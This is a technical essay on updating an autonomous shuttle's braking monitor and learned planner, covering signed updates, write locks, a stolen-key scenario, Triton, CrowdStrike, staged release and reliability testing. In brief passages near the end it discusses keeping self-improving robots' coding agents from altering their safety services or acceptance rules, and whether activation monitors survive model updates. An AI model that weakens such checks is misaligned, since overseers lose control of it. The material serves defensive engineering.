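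The pair list should carry a second signature besides the planner team's, because otherwise a stolen planner key would be enough to approve a new pair. The testers who run the planner against the monitor in service can provide it, using their own offline key. Asking the outside assessor to sign every two weeks would be expensive and would soon become a formality. The main computer checks the list before installing a planner, and the monitor's computer checks it at every start. The brakes stay on if the pair is not listed.

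The Director also needs an accurate record of what is installed. If a shuttle received an update but never confirmed it, *Deployment Best Practices* advises against sending anything that would conflict with the older version, because that version may still be running. This can happen in ordinary use, such as when a shuttle spends two weeks in a garage with no signal.

### Two slots, a release counter and a write lock

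A computer with little storage may have to overwrite its old program while the new one arrives. The Uptane standard recommends backing up the old program elsewhere first, for instance on the Primary. For the shuttle, this would leave the only good copy of the monitor on the planner's computer. The monitor's computer should instead have two storage slots, each large enough for a complete program.

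Monitor 3 runs from slot A while the installer writes monitor 4 to slot B. If the power fails during the write, slot A is untouched. Once the file in slot B has passed every check, the bootloader starts it with the brakes on and runs a self-test, such as showing the monitor an artificial obstacle. If the test fails, the bootloader goes back to slot A. The operator can also use a staged release, trying the new monitor on a few vehicles before the others get it.

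Returning to an earlier monitor is useful after a bad update, but attackers can exploit it. Monitor 3 may have a security flaw that monitor 4 fixed, and monitor 3's signature is still genuine. The release counter prevents an attacker from reinstalling monitor 3, since the computer rejects any file whose counter is lower than the previous file's but accepts one whose counter is equal. *Deployment Best Practices* recommends raising the counter whenever a return to older versions would be dangerous. Versions that differ only in harmless ways can keep the same counter, and the operator can move freely between them.

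If monitor 4 has a higher counter than monitor 3 and then turns out to brake late, the reviewers can still bring monitor 3 back by signing a new description of it with an even higher counter. This requires offline keys and is slower than a one-button rollback. The delay is reasonable for a safety monitor, since someone has to decide that the old flaw is less dangerous than the new one. The bootloader should raise its stored counter only after the new version passes the self-test. If it raises the counter earlier and the new version fails, the shuttle may reject the working program in slot A and have nothing left to run.

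All these checks take place in software, and a program that can write directly to the monitor's memory can bypass them. A hardware write lock closes this gap. Many microcontrollers have memory protection that a program can switch on but that only a restart can switch off. On the shuttle, it would work as follows:

1. At start-up, the bootloader runs from memory that nobody can change after manufacture, and the parking brake is on.
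2. If a new monitor is waiting, the bootloader verifies it and writes it to the unused slot.
3. The bootloader locks both slots, the release counter and the stored braking distances.
4. The monitor starts, and only then can the shuttle release its brakes.

From the third step until the next restart, no software on the shuttle, including the monitor itself, can change the monitor. An emergency fix has to wait until the vehicle can stop and restart, which takes minutes for a shuttle. A bug in the permanent bootloader stays for the life of the chip, so this small program deserves at least as much review as the monitor.

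### If someone steals the planner team's key

Suppose a thief copies the key that the planner team uses to sign its files. The key alone is of little use, because the thief still has to upload a file to the Image repository, which only authorised users can do. So suppose the thief also has a developer's login and waits for the next ordinary release.

The thief replaces planner 43 with a version that drives normally until a certain date and then steers at the nearest obstacle. The testers find nothing wrong and sign the pair. The Director sends the file to the fleet, and every shuttle installs it, because every signature is valid. Uptane explicitly excludes malicious code inside a trusted package from its scope. It refers to companion tools such as in-toto, which records who performed each step in producing a program, but a thief with the right keys could pass some of those checks too.

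So the thief can take over the planner. Taking over the monitor is harder:

- A forged monitor signed with the planner key fails, because the delegation for monitor files requires the monitor team and the assessor.
- A forged monitor disguised as a planner file fails too, because the planner team's delegation does not cover the monitor's hardware.
- The malicious planner can try to write to the monitor's memory from inside the shuttle. The memory is on another computer, and the lock is on.
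- It can throw away new monitor files instead of passing them on. This works, since the main computer handles the downloads. But the monitor's computer signs its own version reports, which the planner cannot forge, so the operator sees that the monitor is out of date or that its reports have stopped.

A thief who also controls the Director could install any monitor that the reviewers once signed, provided that the Image repository still lists it, its counter is high enough and the pair is on the list. With partial verification, the same thief could install any program as the monitor.

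The monitor is therefore intact, but the planner it checks is now designed to cause collisions. The earlier planner gave one hazardous command per 1,000 hours, but a malicious one could give one every minute. In a fleet of 100 shuttles, that makes 6,000 hazardous commands an hour, and a monitor that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 would allow about six collisions in that hour.

If the monitor trips three times within an hour, the shuttle should stay where it is until someone inspects it. With this rule, the whole fleet produces at most 300 trips before it stops, with an expected 0.3 collisions. The rule belongs in the monitor, behind the write lock, because a malicious planner would ignore it. However, the rule also lets a thief immobilise the fleet at will, and stopped shuttles could block an ambulance.

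To recover, the Targets role removes the stolen key from the delegation and adds a new one. *Deployment Best Practices* recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, because it is hard to be sure that a compromised computer has accepted a remote repair. This is easier for shuttles that return to a depot every night than for private cars.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

Uptane is voluntary. In many countries, the legal requirements come from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which entered into force on January 22, 2021. It covers vehicles that permit software updates and sets requirements for both the manufacturer and the vehicle.

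The manufacturer must have a software update management system, meaning a documented set of procedures that an approval authority assesses and certifies. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, lists what the manufacturer must record for each update:

- its purpose
- the systems or functions that it may affect
- whether it affects requirements under which an authority approved the vehicle
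- how and under what conditions the vehicle may install it
- confirmation that it has passed adequate verification and validation

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to identify dependencies between the updated system and others. For the shuttle, the manufacturer would have to record in the file on planner 42 whether that planner affects the monitor. It can record "no effect" if it can support that claim. If an update changes an approved function, such as emergency braking, the authority may have to extend the approval before the vehicles receive the update.

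The software identification number, or RXSWIN, links an update to an approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software relevant to braking under Regulation 13 would have an R13SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the programs each number covers. According to a summary by the Italian engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the number must be readable from the vehicle and protected against changes.

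An RXSWIN is tied to the approval and has to change only when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Correcting a message format in the monitor might not change it. Two shuttles with the same RXSWIN may therefore run different monitors, so an assessor still needs the hashes in the version reports.

For over-the-air updates, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the update, and the manufacturer must show that installation is safe. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Users must be told about the update beforehand and, afterward, whether it succeeded. The shuttle meets most of these requirements by having two slots and keeping its brakes on during installation.

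Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 changed the rules on identification numbers. They became binding on June 4, 2026 for every country that applies the regulation, after none objected within six months, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records 42 votes in favour and none against.

The details are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises one reading, under which updating registered vehicles requires an RXSWIN for every approval the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for that system. If so, an operator who expects to update the monitor should make sure that its braking approval has an RXSWIN from the start. A GlobalAutoRegs document list shows that in May 2026 regulators were also discussing a proposal to add software identification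 to the individual regulations on braking, emergency braking and automated lane keeping.

ISO 24089 is the engineering counterpart to Regulation 156. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, calls it the closest applicable standard to the regulation in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. ISO 24089 sets requirements for the organisation, the individual update project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes a proposed revision of the regulation's interpretation document, which is non-binding guidance and cites ISO 24089 in support.

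Neither text requires a separate update channel for safety monitors. The regulation sets out what the update process must achieve, such as protecting files from tampering, and its requirements are the same whether the file contains a planner, a monitor or a map. A manufacturer that signs the planner and monitor together with one key can comply with both texts. An assessor who argues that independence calls for separate keys can look for evidence in the manufacturer's record of what each update affects.

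### The Triton attack

Uptane also doesn't cover some routes into a vehicle, including the diagnostic port that mechanics use to program its computers. The Triton attack shows the danger of leaving a protective system's own programming route open.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex units from Schneider Electric, were there only to shut the plant down if it became dangerous. They were separate from the computers that ran the process, and engineers programmed them from a dedicated workstation. In charges made public in March 2022, the US Department of Justice accused an employee of a Russian research institute of taking part. The department said the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal.

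Each controller had a physical key switch with a run position, which blocked changes to the controller's program, and a program position, which allowed changes from the workstation. Somebody had left the switch in the program position, and the intruders, who had gained access to the workstation, loaded their malware the way an engineer would load an update.

The attackers made a mistake. The Justice Department says their malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The controllers' response to the fault prevented something worse, and investigators then found the malware.

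This plant's protective controllers had much of what advocates of a separate update route ask for, including their own hardware, their own programming tool and a hardware lock. IEC 61511's advice on programming access would not have helped, because it concerns changes to non-safety software and the intruders used the safety system's own tool. After the attack, Schneider Electric and the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised plants to leave the key in the run position except during planned changes, raise an alarm whenever it is in the program position, and keep safety controllers on an isolated network. According to CISA's analysis, the malware could work with the key in any position once loaded, so locking a controller afterwards would not stop it.

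The shuttle's write lock does the same job as that key switch, and people will also forget to close it if it depends on them, so it should close automatically at every start. The diagnostic port needs the same signature checks as the wireless route, because a mechanic's laptop can carry malware as easily as an engineering workstation. The bootloader should also verify the installed monitor again at each start, to detect any change made while the lock was open.

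Refineries run for months without stopping, so engineers sometimes have to change a safety program while the process continues. A shuttle can stop for every change, so its designers can impose the stricter rule that the brakes stay on while the monitor's memory is open for writing.

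## Testing and releasing a change to the monitor

The update channel delivers any change the reviewers approve, even a mistaken one. Suppose the depot tests the shuttles' brakes and finds that, on damp leaves, a full shuttle with worn pads slows at 2.5 m/s². Monitor 3 uses a figure of 3 m/s², so engineers propose monitor 4, which is identical except that it uses 2.5 m/s². At 8 m/s, monitor 4 would start braking 17.6 metres from an obstacle instead of 15.5.

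### Missed hazards and needless trips

A monitor can miss a hazard, or it can brake when there is none. If the real brakes are weaker than the monitor assumes, the shuttle may still be moving when it reaches the obstacle. In the worst case, where the obstacle was just outside the limit at the previous check:

collision speed = speed × √(1 − real braking / assumed braking)

On damp leaves, monitor 3 could let a shuttle hit a pedestrian at 8 × √(1 − 2.5/3) = 3.3 m/s, or about 12 km/h.

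A more cautious value for the assumed braking brings the distance at which the monitor trips closer to the distance the planner normally keeps. Suppose the planner normally brakes at 2 m/s² and stops 2 metres short of an obstacle. During the stop, the shuttle is 2 + speed²/4 metres from the obstacle. The monitor trips if that distance falls below 0.6 × speed + speed²/(2 × assumed braking), where the 0.6 seconds are the braking delay plus one check cycle. The table gives the smallest margin between these two distances during a stop from 8 m/s.

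| Braking assumed by the monitor | Monitor brakes at (8 m/s) | Smallest margin in an ordinary stop | Worst collision speed on damp leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.8 m | 1.3 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 13.9 m | 1.2 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (monitor 3) | 15.5 m | 0.9 m | 3.3 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² (monitor 4) | 17.6 m | 0.2 m | No collision |
| 2 m/s² | 20.8 m | None: it trips at every stop | No collision |

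With a margin of 0.2 metres, a small error in the distance reading can trip monitor 4. If the shuttle makes 20 stops an hour and the monitor trips needlessly at one stop in 100, it does so 20,000 times in 100,000 hours. If one in 10,000 of those false alarms injures a standing passenger, two people get hurt. Over the same period the planner gives 100 hazardous commands, and if 1% of them come on damp leaves, monitor 4 prevents about one low-speed collision. On these invented figures, it is hard to say which monitor is safer.

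The planner team can improve the trade-off by having the planner brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. It then starts slowing earlier, and the margin under monitor 4 grows from 0.2 to 1.3 metres. This planner also works with monitor 3, so it should ship before monitor 4.

Needless trips can also disrupt other machines. In November 2026, according to *אחרי 18 שעות של כאוס* on the Israeli news site ynet, Microsoft's automatic health checks removed overloaded mail servers from service and moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Microsoft had not yet published its official report. Similarly, a shuttle that stops needlessly in a narrow street becomes an obstacle for the one behind it.

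### Checking the change before release

Engineers start with an impact analysis, which lists everything that uses the changed number or depends on its effect. For monitor 4, the list includes the limit at which the planner may drive again after a trip, and the obstacle sensor, whose 21-metre range still covers 17.6 metres. It also includes the start-up self-test. If that test shows an artificial obstacle at 16 metres and expects no braking, monitor 4 will correctly brake and so fail the test, and the bootloader will restore monitor 3.

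They then re-run the computer-checked proof of the switching logic with the new value. The proof can confirm that 17.6 metres is enough only on the assumption that the brakes achieve 2.5 m/s², so a second group of technicians should check that assumption by repeating the measurements on other shuttles.

Programmers often make mistakes at limits, such as writing "less than" for "less than or equal to" or rounding a number the wrong way. So at 8 m/s, testers place simulated obstacles at 17.5, 17.6 and 17.7 metres, and repeat this at other speeds. They also try inputs that should never occur, such as a speed of 9 m/s, a distance of zero or a reading that has frozen.

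For a program this simple, testers can go further and try every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, 32 cores could cover every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags within a day. The shuttle's speed and distance, each in steps of one centimetre, give about 1.7 million combinations, which would take less than three minutes. Such a test covers only a single decision, not timing or faults that build up over many cycles. It also needs a correct answer for every case, and if testers calculate those answers with a formula copied from the program, the test won't detect mistakes in that formula.

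Next, testers replay recorded operation. A fleet of 100 shuttles running continuously records 73,000 hours in a month, and a computer can feed the sensor data to both monitors and compare when each one trips. This gives a good estimate of needless trips under the planner used in the recordings. It is weaker evidence about missed hazards, because those hours include only about 73 hazardous commands, and recordings from July include no damp leaves. The recording also can't show what would have happened after monitor 4 braked, because the recorded shuttle did not brake at that point.

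Finally, monitor 4 runs silently in working shuttles. It receives live data and logs its decisions while monitor 3 keeps control of the brakes, much as Sha and colleagues ran new controllers in parallel with old ones. The two monitors should disagree only when the obstacle is between their limits, which are 15.5 and 17.6 metres at 8 m/s. Any other disagreement points to a defect in one of them or in the test setup. The silent copy must not take processor time that monitor 3 needs. If the monitor's computer cannot run both, a few shuttles can carry a second identical computer. Running the copy on the planner's computer would be easier but would test a different build.

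### Releasing to small groups

The operator might install monitor 4 on two shuttles for two weeks, then on 10, then 40, then the rest. Microsoft advises customers of its Defender security software to put less valuable machines in the earlier groups. For the shuttles, that could mean a quiet route with an attendant on board, though some faults may not appear there. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston says release groups help prevent "false assumptions" about location and hardware. The second group should therefore include the oldest brakes and the steepest route.

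Engineers need to set the conditions for stopping before the first installation, because a team that has spent weeks on a change will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Suppose that the replay predicts one trip per 100 hours with the gentler planner. Two shuttles run for 672 hours in two weeks, so the operator should expect about seven trips. The release stops if:

- a shuttle fails the daily test with an artificial obstacle, or brakes late in it
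- a shuttle comes closer to an obstacle than the calculation allows
- the two shuttles trip 14 times or more, which has a probability of less than 1% if the prediction is right
- they don't trip at all, which has a probability of about 1 in 800
- a version report is missing or lists an unapproved pair.

Operators could easily forget the fourth condition, since two weeks without a trip look like success. They are also what a dead monitor produces.

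After a stop, the shuttles go back to monitor 3 and stay off the leafy route. Engineers fix the fault and test again, but the failed trial remains in the record.

Safety standards require more independence between authors and reviewers as the integrity level rises. For this ASIL D monitor, the roles could be as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Who they must be independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | The author drafts it and a reviewer completes it | The reviewer: the author and the planner team |
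| Proof | A verification engineer | The author of the change |
| Brake measurements | A second group of technicians | Whoever proposed the new value |
| Boundary tests | A tester working from the requirement | The author of the code |
| Replay and silent running | Testers who choose the recordings and routes themselves | The author and the planner team |
| Decision to stop | The operator's safety manager | Anyone with a target for the release date |
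| Final approval | The outside assessor | The company |

### Why testing alone is not enough

Silent running and small groups produce hours without a failure. If a monitor fails at a constant rate, the probability of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−rate × n). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The first group's 672 hours would only show that the monitor fails less than once in 224 hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about three million hours. Running day and night, one shuttle would need 342 years to reach that total, and 100 shuttles would need nearly three and a half. Each change to the monitor restarts the count, so a fleet that size would never finish if its monitor changed twice a year.

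Testing takes a long time even when the reliability target is modest. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, estimates that it takes about 200 days to show a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence. He adds that engineers must repeat the test after a change unless they can formally show that the change cannot affect reliability. This exception doesn't cover Monitor 4, because it is meant to brake at a different distance.

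Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at life-critical levels, even for fault-tolerant software. IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, most strongly for validating SIL 4 systems. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard describes the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability this way. Cautious assumptions require even more testing. In examples from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a conventional calculation requires 4,602 demands without a failure, and a conservative one requires between 46,861 and 51,882.

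The shuttle's monitor has an easier target because the planner seldom gives a hazardous command. If the monitor may miss 1 hazard in 1,000, the same formula requires 3,000 simulated emergencies without a miss, which a computer can run overnight. But the simulation has to assume a braking deceleration, and if it assumes 3 m/s², monitor 3 passes every test. The safety claim therefore needs the brake measurements and the proof as well as the tests.

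### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that watches a computer for signs of an attack and can block what it finds. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine.

Falcon had two update routes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tested new program code automatically and manually, then released it to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which tells the program what patterns to look for, took a faster route so it could keep up with attackers. A program called the Content Validator checked each file before release, but CrowdStrike didn't stage the rollout and customers couldn't delay it.

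In February 2024, CrowdStrike released code with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never had to look up the missing value. A stress test in March and four content releases that spring also caused no problems.

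On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out content that required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator accepted this content because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the program had a list of only 20 values and no check to stop it reading past the end. Reading the 21st value crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had relied on the March test, the validator and four earlier successful releases. Four successes are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53% per release. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them used the 21st field.

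CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had crashed could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospital networks from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The network scans couldn't show whether any patient was harmed. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives an estimated cost to companies of $5.4 billion.

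### What has changed since

CrowdStrike reports that it corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program reading past the end of the list. It says its build tools now compare the number of inputs that a template defines with the number that the code supplies, its automated tests put a specific value in every field, and new content goes to small groups first. It also reports hiring two outside firms to review the code and the release process. Its *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and that customers can lock their machines to a particular content version.

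Microsoft now requires members of its antivirus programme to release updates gradually, in groups, and monitor the results, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In November 2026, it also made generally available a platform that lets security products work outside the kernel. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027, in addition to CrowdStrike's kernel protections, and that Microsoft has not banned security software from the kernel.

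In late May 2026, Microsoft began sending updates for part of Defender, its own protective software, separately from the monthly Windows updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). So Microsoft did not respond to the outage by tying protective software more closely to the system it protects.

The same kind of fault has recurred elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that the internet company Cloudflare had its worst outage in six years in November 2025, when a configuration file for its bot-detection system grew larger than expected and caused crashes across its network.

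### How far the comparison holds

Like the shuttle's monitor, Falcon can override other software and runs on a whole fleet at once. Its update route was also separate from Windows's, but this separation did not catch the error. Loading the new content into the actual program on a few test machines before release would probably have caught it.

The shuttle's engineers have much less justification for a fast update route than a security company does. Attackers invent new methods every week, so a security company that takes a month to test each detection pattern leaves its customers exposed. The shuttle's monitor depends on brakes, sensors and speed, which change about twice a year.

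A crashed Windows machine has no simpler system to take over, but a shuttle whose monitor crashes should stop with its brakes on. Crashes across the fleet would strand passengers, much as the outage did, and the operator would know within minutes. A monitor that brakes two metres too late gives no such warning, so the daily obstacle test has to continue throughout the rollout.

### Thresholds and settings need the same checks as code

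Engineers should verify a monitor's thresholds and settings as thoroughly as its code, with the same reviewers, tests, signatures and staged release. Even a change to one number in monitor 4 should go through the full procedure. CrowdStrike's faulty file was "configuration data" and "not code", as the company stresses, but it still determined what the program did.

Every setting also needs a test with a value that affects the result. Suppose the monitor has a setting for the slope of the road, and every test so far has used a slope of zero. The shuttle is then given a route with a downhill slope of 2 degrees, and an engineer enters "2", which the program reads as 2%. The earlier tests could not have revealed this error, because zero degrees and zero per cent are the same slope. If the brakes slow the shuttle at 2.5 m/s² on flat ground, it needs 19.6 metres to stop on this slope, but the monitor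 triggers the brakes only 18.7 metres from an obstacle, so the shuttle can hit it at 2 m/s.

Even a more cautious value can be dangerous. At 2 m/s², the monitor would apply full braking at every ordinary stop. Urgent changes therefore need full testing too, although teams will want a shortcut, perhaps one limited to more cautious values. If the brakes turn out to be weaker than expected, the operator can take the shuttles off the affected route the same day, without a new file, and then test the new monitor properly.

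## Re-checking an unchanged monitor after each controller update

Most planner releases don't change the monitor. Its file stays behind the write lock with the same signatures and proof. That proof holds for any planner, but the shuttle's accident rate also depends on how often the monitor has to correct the planner, what units the planner's commands use, how much network traffic the planner creates and where the monitor gets its distances. A new planner can change all of these without altering the monitor.

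### More hazardous commands

The old planner gave one hazardous command per 1,000 hours and the monitor missed 1 in 1,000, which led to 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. Suppose a new planner drives faster and more smoothly but gives 20 hazardous commands per 1,000 hours:

accident rate = (20 / 1,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

For 100 shuttles running continuously, this means an accident about every three weeks instead of every 14 months. The same formula, turned round, gives a release criterion for the planner:

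permitted rate of hazardous commands = (tolerable accident rate − rate from shared causes) / monitor's miss rate

If the operator tolerates two accidents per million hours, and bad monitor releases and the shared installer account for 0.5 of those, the planner may issue at most 1.5 hazardous commands per 1,000 hours. The new planner issues 13 times that many.

A two-week trial on two shuttles (672 hours) would expose such a planner. Engineers would expect it to give about 13 hazardous commands, compared with 0.7 from the old planner. If they stop the trial and reject the planner at the fourth hazardous command, they would wrongly reject a planner as good as the old one about once in 200 trials, and accept the bad one less than once in 1,000. But a planner that gives three hazardous commands per 1,000 hours, twice the limit, would pass 85% of the time.

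Simulation has to detect these smaller differences. If a planner's true rate is one hazardous command per 1,000 hours, a test needs about 45,000 simulated hours to have a 90% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is within the limit of 1.5. The simulator may itself be a learned model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that the value of such evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A simulator trained on the same recordings as the planner may leave out the same rare situations.

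A new planner can also cause more accidents even if it gives fewer hazardous commands. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 50 hazards that begin beside parked vans and almost none of the others. If 5% of the old planner's hazards begin there, the overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. The new planner gives half as many hazardous commands, but 40% of them occur beside parked vans. The overall miss rate rises to 8 in 1,000, and the accident rate quadruples to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers therefore need to count hazards by type and test the monitor against the new mix.

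Counting trips is easier, since the monitor logs them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more frequent interventions among the signs that safety margins may be shrinking, even when nothing has failed yet. However, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) found in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* that interventions alone are a poor measure of how well a controller performs. They simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A "shield" replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. When they made the vehicle lighter or let it accelerate harder, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often.

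Extra interventions did no harm in that simulation because an up-to-date shield prevented every collision. The shuttle's monitor misses some hazards, so extra demands on the monitor add risk. The monitor's log also includes needless interventions, and engineers have to simulate what the planner would have done next to distinguish them from real hazards.

The criterion should also require the shuttle to complete its journeys, because a planner that keeps the shuttle in the depot gives no hazardous commands. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot that completed no tasks because its developers had mistakenly placed a forbidden zone over its workspace. The robot would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only safety violations.

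People under pressure to release a planner should not be able to relax the limit. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that help to improve their own software, describes one system whose coding agents cannot modify its safety services and another whose updater cannot weaken the acceptance rule. The shuttle's operator can apply the same principle by giving control of the limit to the testers who sign the list of permitted pairs. The survey also warns that an overall improvement can hide new failures in cases that the previous version handled correctly, so testers should run each new planner through every situation that has ever caused a genuine trip.

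### Changed units and changed brakes

A learned controller often produces numbers on an abstract scale, such as −1 to 1. Other software uses statistics from the training data to convert them into physical commands. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that updating these statistics shifts the scale, so engineers need to recheck any limit expressed on the old scale.

The shuttle's brake controller caps the planner's braking at a gentle level, say 2 m/s². If 1 on the planner's scale means 4 m/s², an engineer might write this cap as 0.5. The next training set contains harder stops, and 1 comes to mean 6 m/s². The unchanged cap now allows 3 m/s², enough to make standing passengers stumble. The engineer can avoid this by writing the cap in m/s² and applying it after converting the planner's output to that unit. There is no such simple fix for a monitor trained on one network's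 internal signals. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines how reliable monitors of this kind remain after language models are updated.

A new planner can also change the vehicle's physical condition. If it brakes later and harder than the old one, the pads wear faster and the brakes run hotter, and the shuttle may no longer achieve the 3 m/s² deceleration that its monitor assumes.

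Stolz and colleagues tested a monitor whose assumptions about the vehicle were out of date. Their shield applied a braking rule like the shuttle's, using stored values for the vehicle's mass and braking force. They trained five controllers with a braking force of 2 and a mass of 1, then varied the force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. When the shield kept the old values, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. At half the braking force, for example, the vehicle needs twice the stopping distance the shield allows. Correcting the shield's values eliminated the collisions in every setting. In many settings, fine-tuning or retraining the controllers as well made little difference.

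This was a simple simulation without noise, and the shield could read the correct braking force directly from it. On the shuttle, technicians have to measure the force. They should repeat the brake measurements a few weeks after any planner release that changes how the shuttle brakes.

### Contracts for timing and resources

Timing is easier to check in advance. *Safeguarding Over-the-Air-Updates*, by Grüttner, Schlender and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes a method based on assume/guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it will deliver if those needs are met. For example, it might guarantee that an output follows each input within a set time.

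In their example, four components, A to D, process images and make decisions, and an engineer wants to replace C with a new version, C′. The supplier delivers C′ with its source code and a specification of its timing and resource needs. Before anyone installs C′ in a vehicle, a virtual integration test checks all the contracts on a computer. The test has to confirm that the assumptions in the contract for C′ will be met, and that those in its neighbours' contracts will still be met. If any check fails, the vehicle keeps C.

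The shuttle's contracts might look like this.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A new distance reading every 0.1 s | A brake command within 0.05 s of a reading that requires one |
| Network | Each sender stays within its agreed share | Delivery within 0.05 s |
| Brakes | An intact command from the network | Full braking within 0.4 s |
| Planner | Its own processor and 4 GB of memory | Use of no more than 20% of the network |

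The first three guarantees add up to the half-second delay used in the monitor's stopping distance. Suppose the new planner sends much more detailed path data and needs 60% of the network. The virtual test rejects the update because this exceeds the planner's 20% share. Without the test, the extra traffic might delay a brake command by 0.2 seconds. The shuttle would travel another 1.6 metres before braking and could hit an obstacle at 3.1 m/s.

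The test depends on accurate figures in the contracts, but a program's running time varies. Grüttner and colleagues therefore add observers that compare measured timings with the specified distribution while the vehicle operates. In their test setup, observers track how long camera images take to cross the network and be processed by the software. Reading a processor's performance counters requires extra instructions, which can cause delays. The researchers recommend doing the heavier analysis on a separate machine.

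The European research project UP2DATE set out to build such contracts into the update process. Agirre, Onaindia and colleagues explain in *UP2DATE* that horizontal contracts cover dependencies between connected programs, such as the order and timing of their messages. Vertical contracts cover what a program needs from the hardware and software beneath it, such as memory and processor time. Before applying an update, the vehicle compares the update's requirements with its own current load. For the shuttle, the agreement between planner and network would be part of a vertical contract, and the monitor's need for a reading every 0.1 seconds would be part of a horizontal one.

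*Safety and Security Concept for Software Updates on Mixed-criticality Systems*, by Mugarza, Yarza and colleagues, includes these checks in a ten-step update cycle. Engineers check the new component during design, and the system runs compatibility and integration tests before it authorises installation. After installation, the system verifies the program and its dependencies, then monitors them in operation. According to the paper, safety and security engineers often disagree about updates because confidence in a program's safety grows with its time in service, while confidence in its security declines as people discover new flaws. Both effects apply to a braking monitor that stays unchanged.

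These two papers present a plan and a risk assessment, not results from vehicles in service. Their contracts also don't establish whether a learned controller's decisions are safe, which is the most important question about it. UP2DATE's contracts can include permitted ranges of values, which would catch a planner that commands 80 m/s instead of 8. But the planner can send a permitted steering angle on time, within its memory budget, and still steer toward a lamp post. When Grüttner and colleagues write that a successful test guarantees the "correct execution" of C′, they mean only that C′ meets its timing and resource contracts.

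UP2DATE's designers hoped that contracts would let engineers test only the updated module. This is reasonable for timing and memory if the contracts are accurate. For behaviour, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback. This is better advice for the shuttle because the planner determines the speeds and distances at which the monitor must act, even though the two programs exchange no commands.

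### When the monitor and planner share their perception

A braking rule depends on accurate distance readings. If the distance reading is 20% too high, the shuttle's monitor receives a reading of 15.5 metres when the obstacle is 12.9 metres away. The monitor still brakes as designed, but in the worst case the shuttle hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s.

Many vehicles get such distances from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the planner uses the same network, one error can mislead both programs. Suppose that one in ten of the planner's hazardous commands occurs because this network has overlooked an obstacle. The monitor then overlooks it too:

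accident rate from shared perception = (1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

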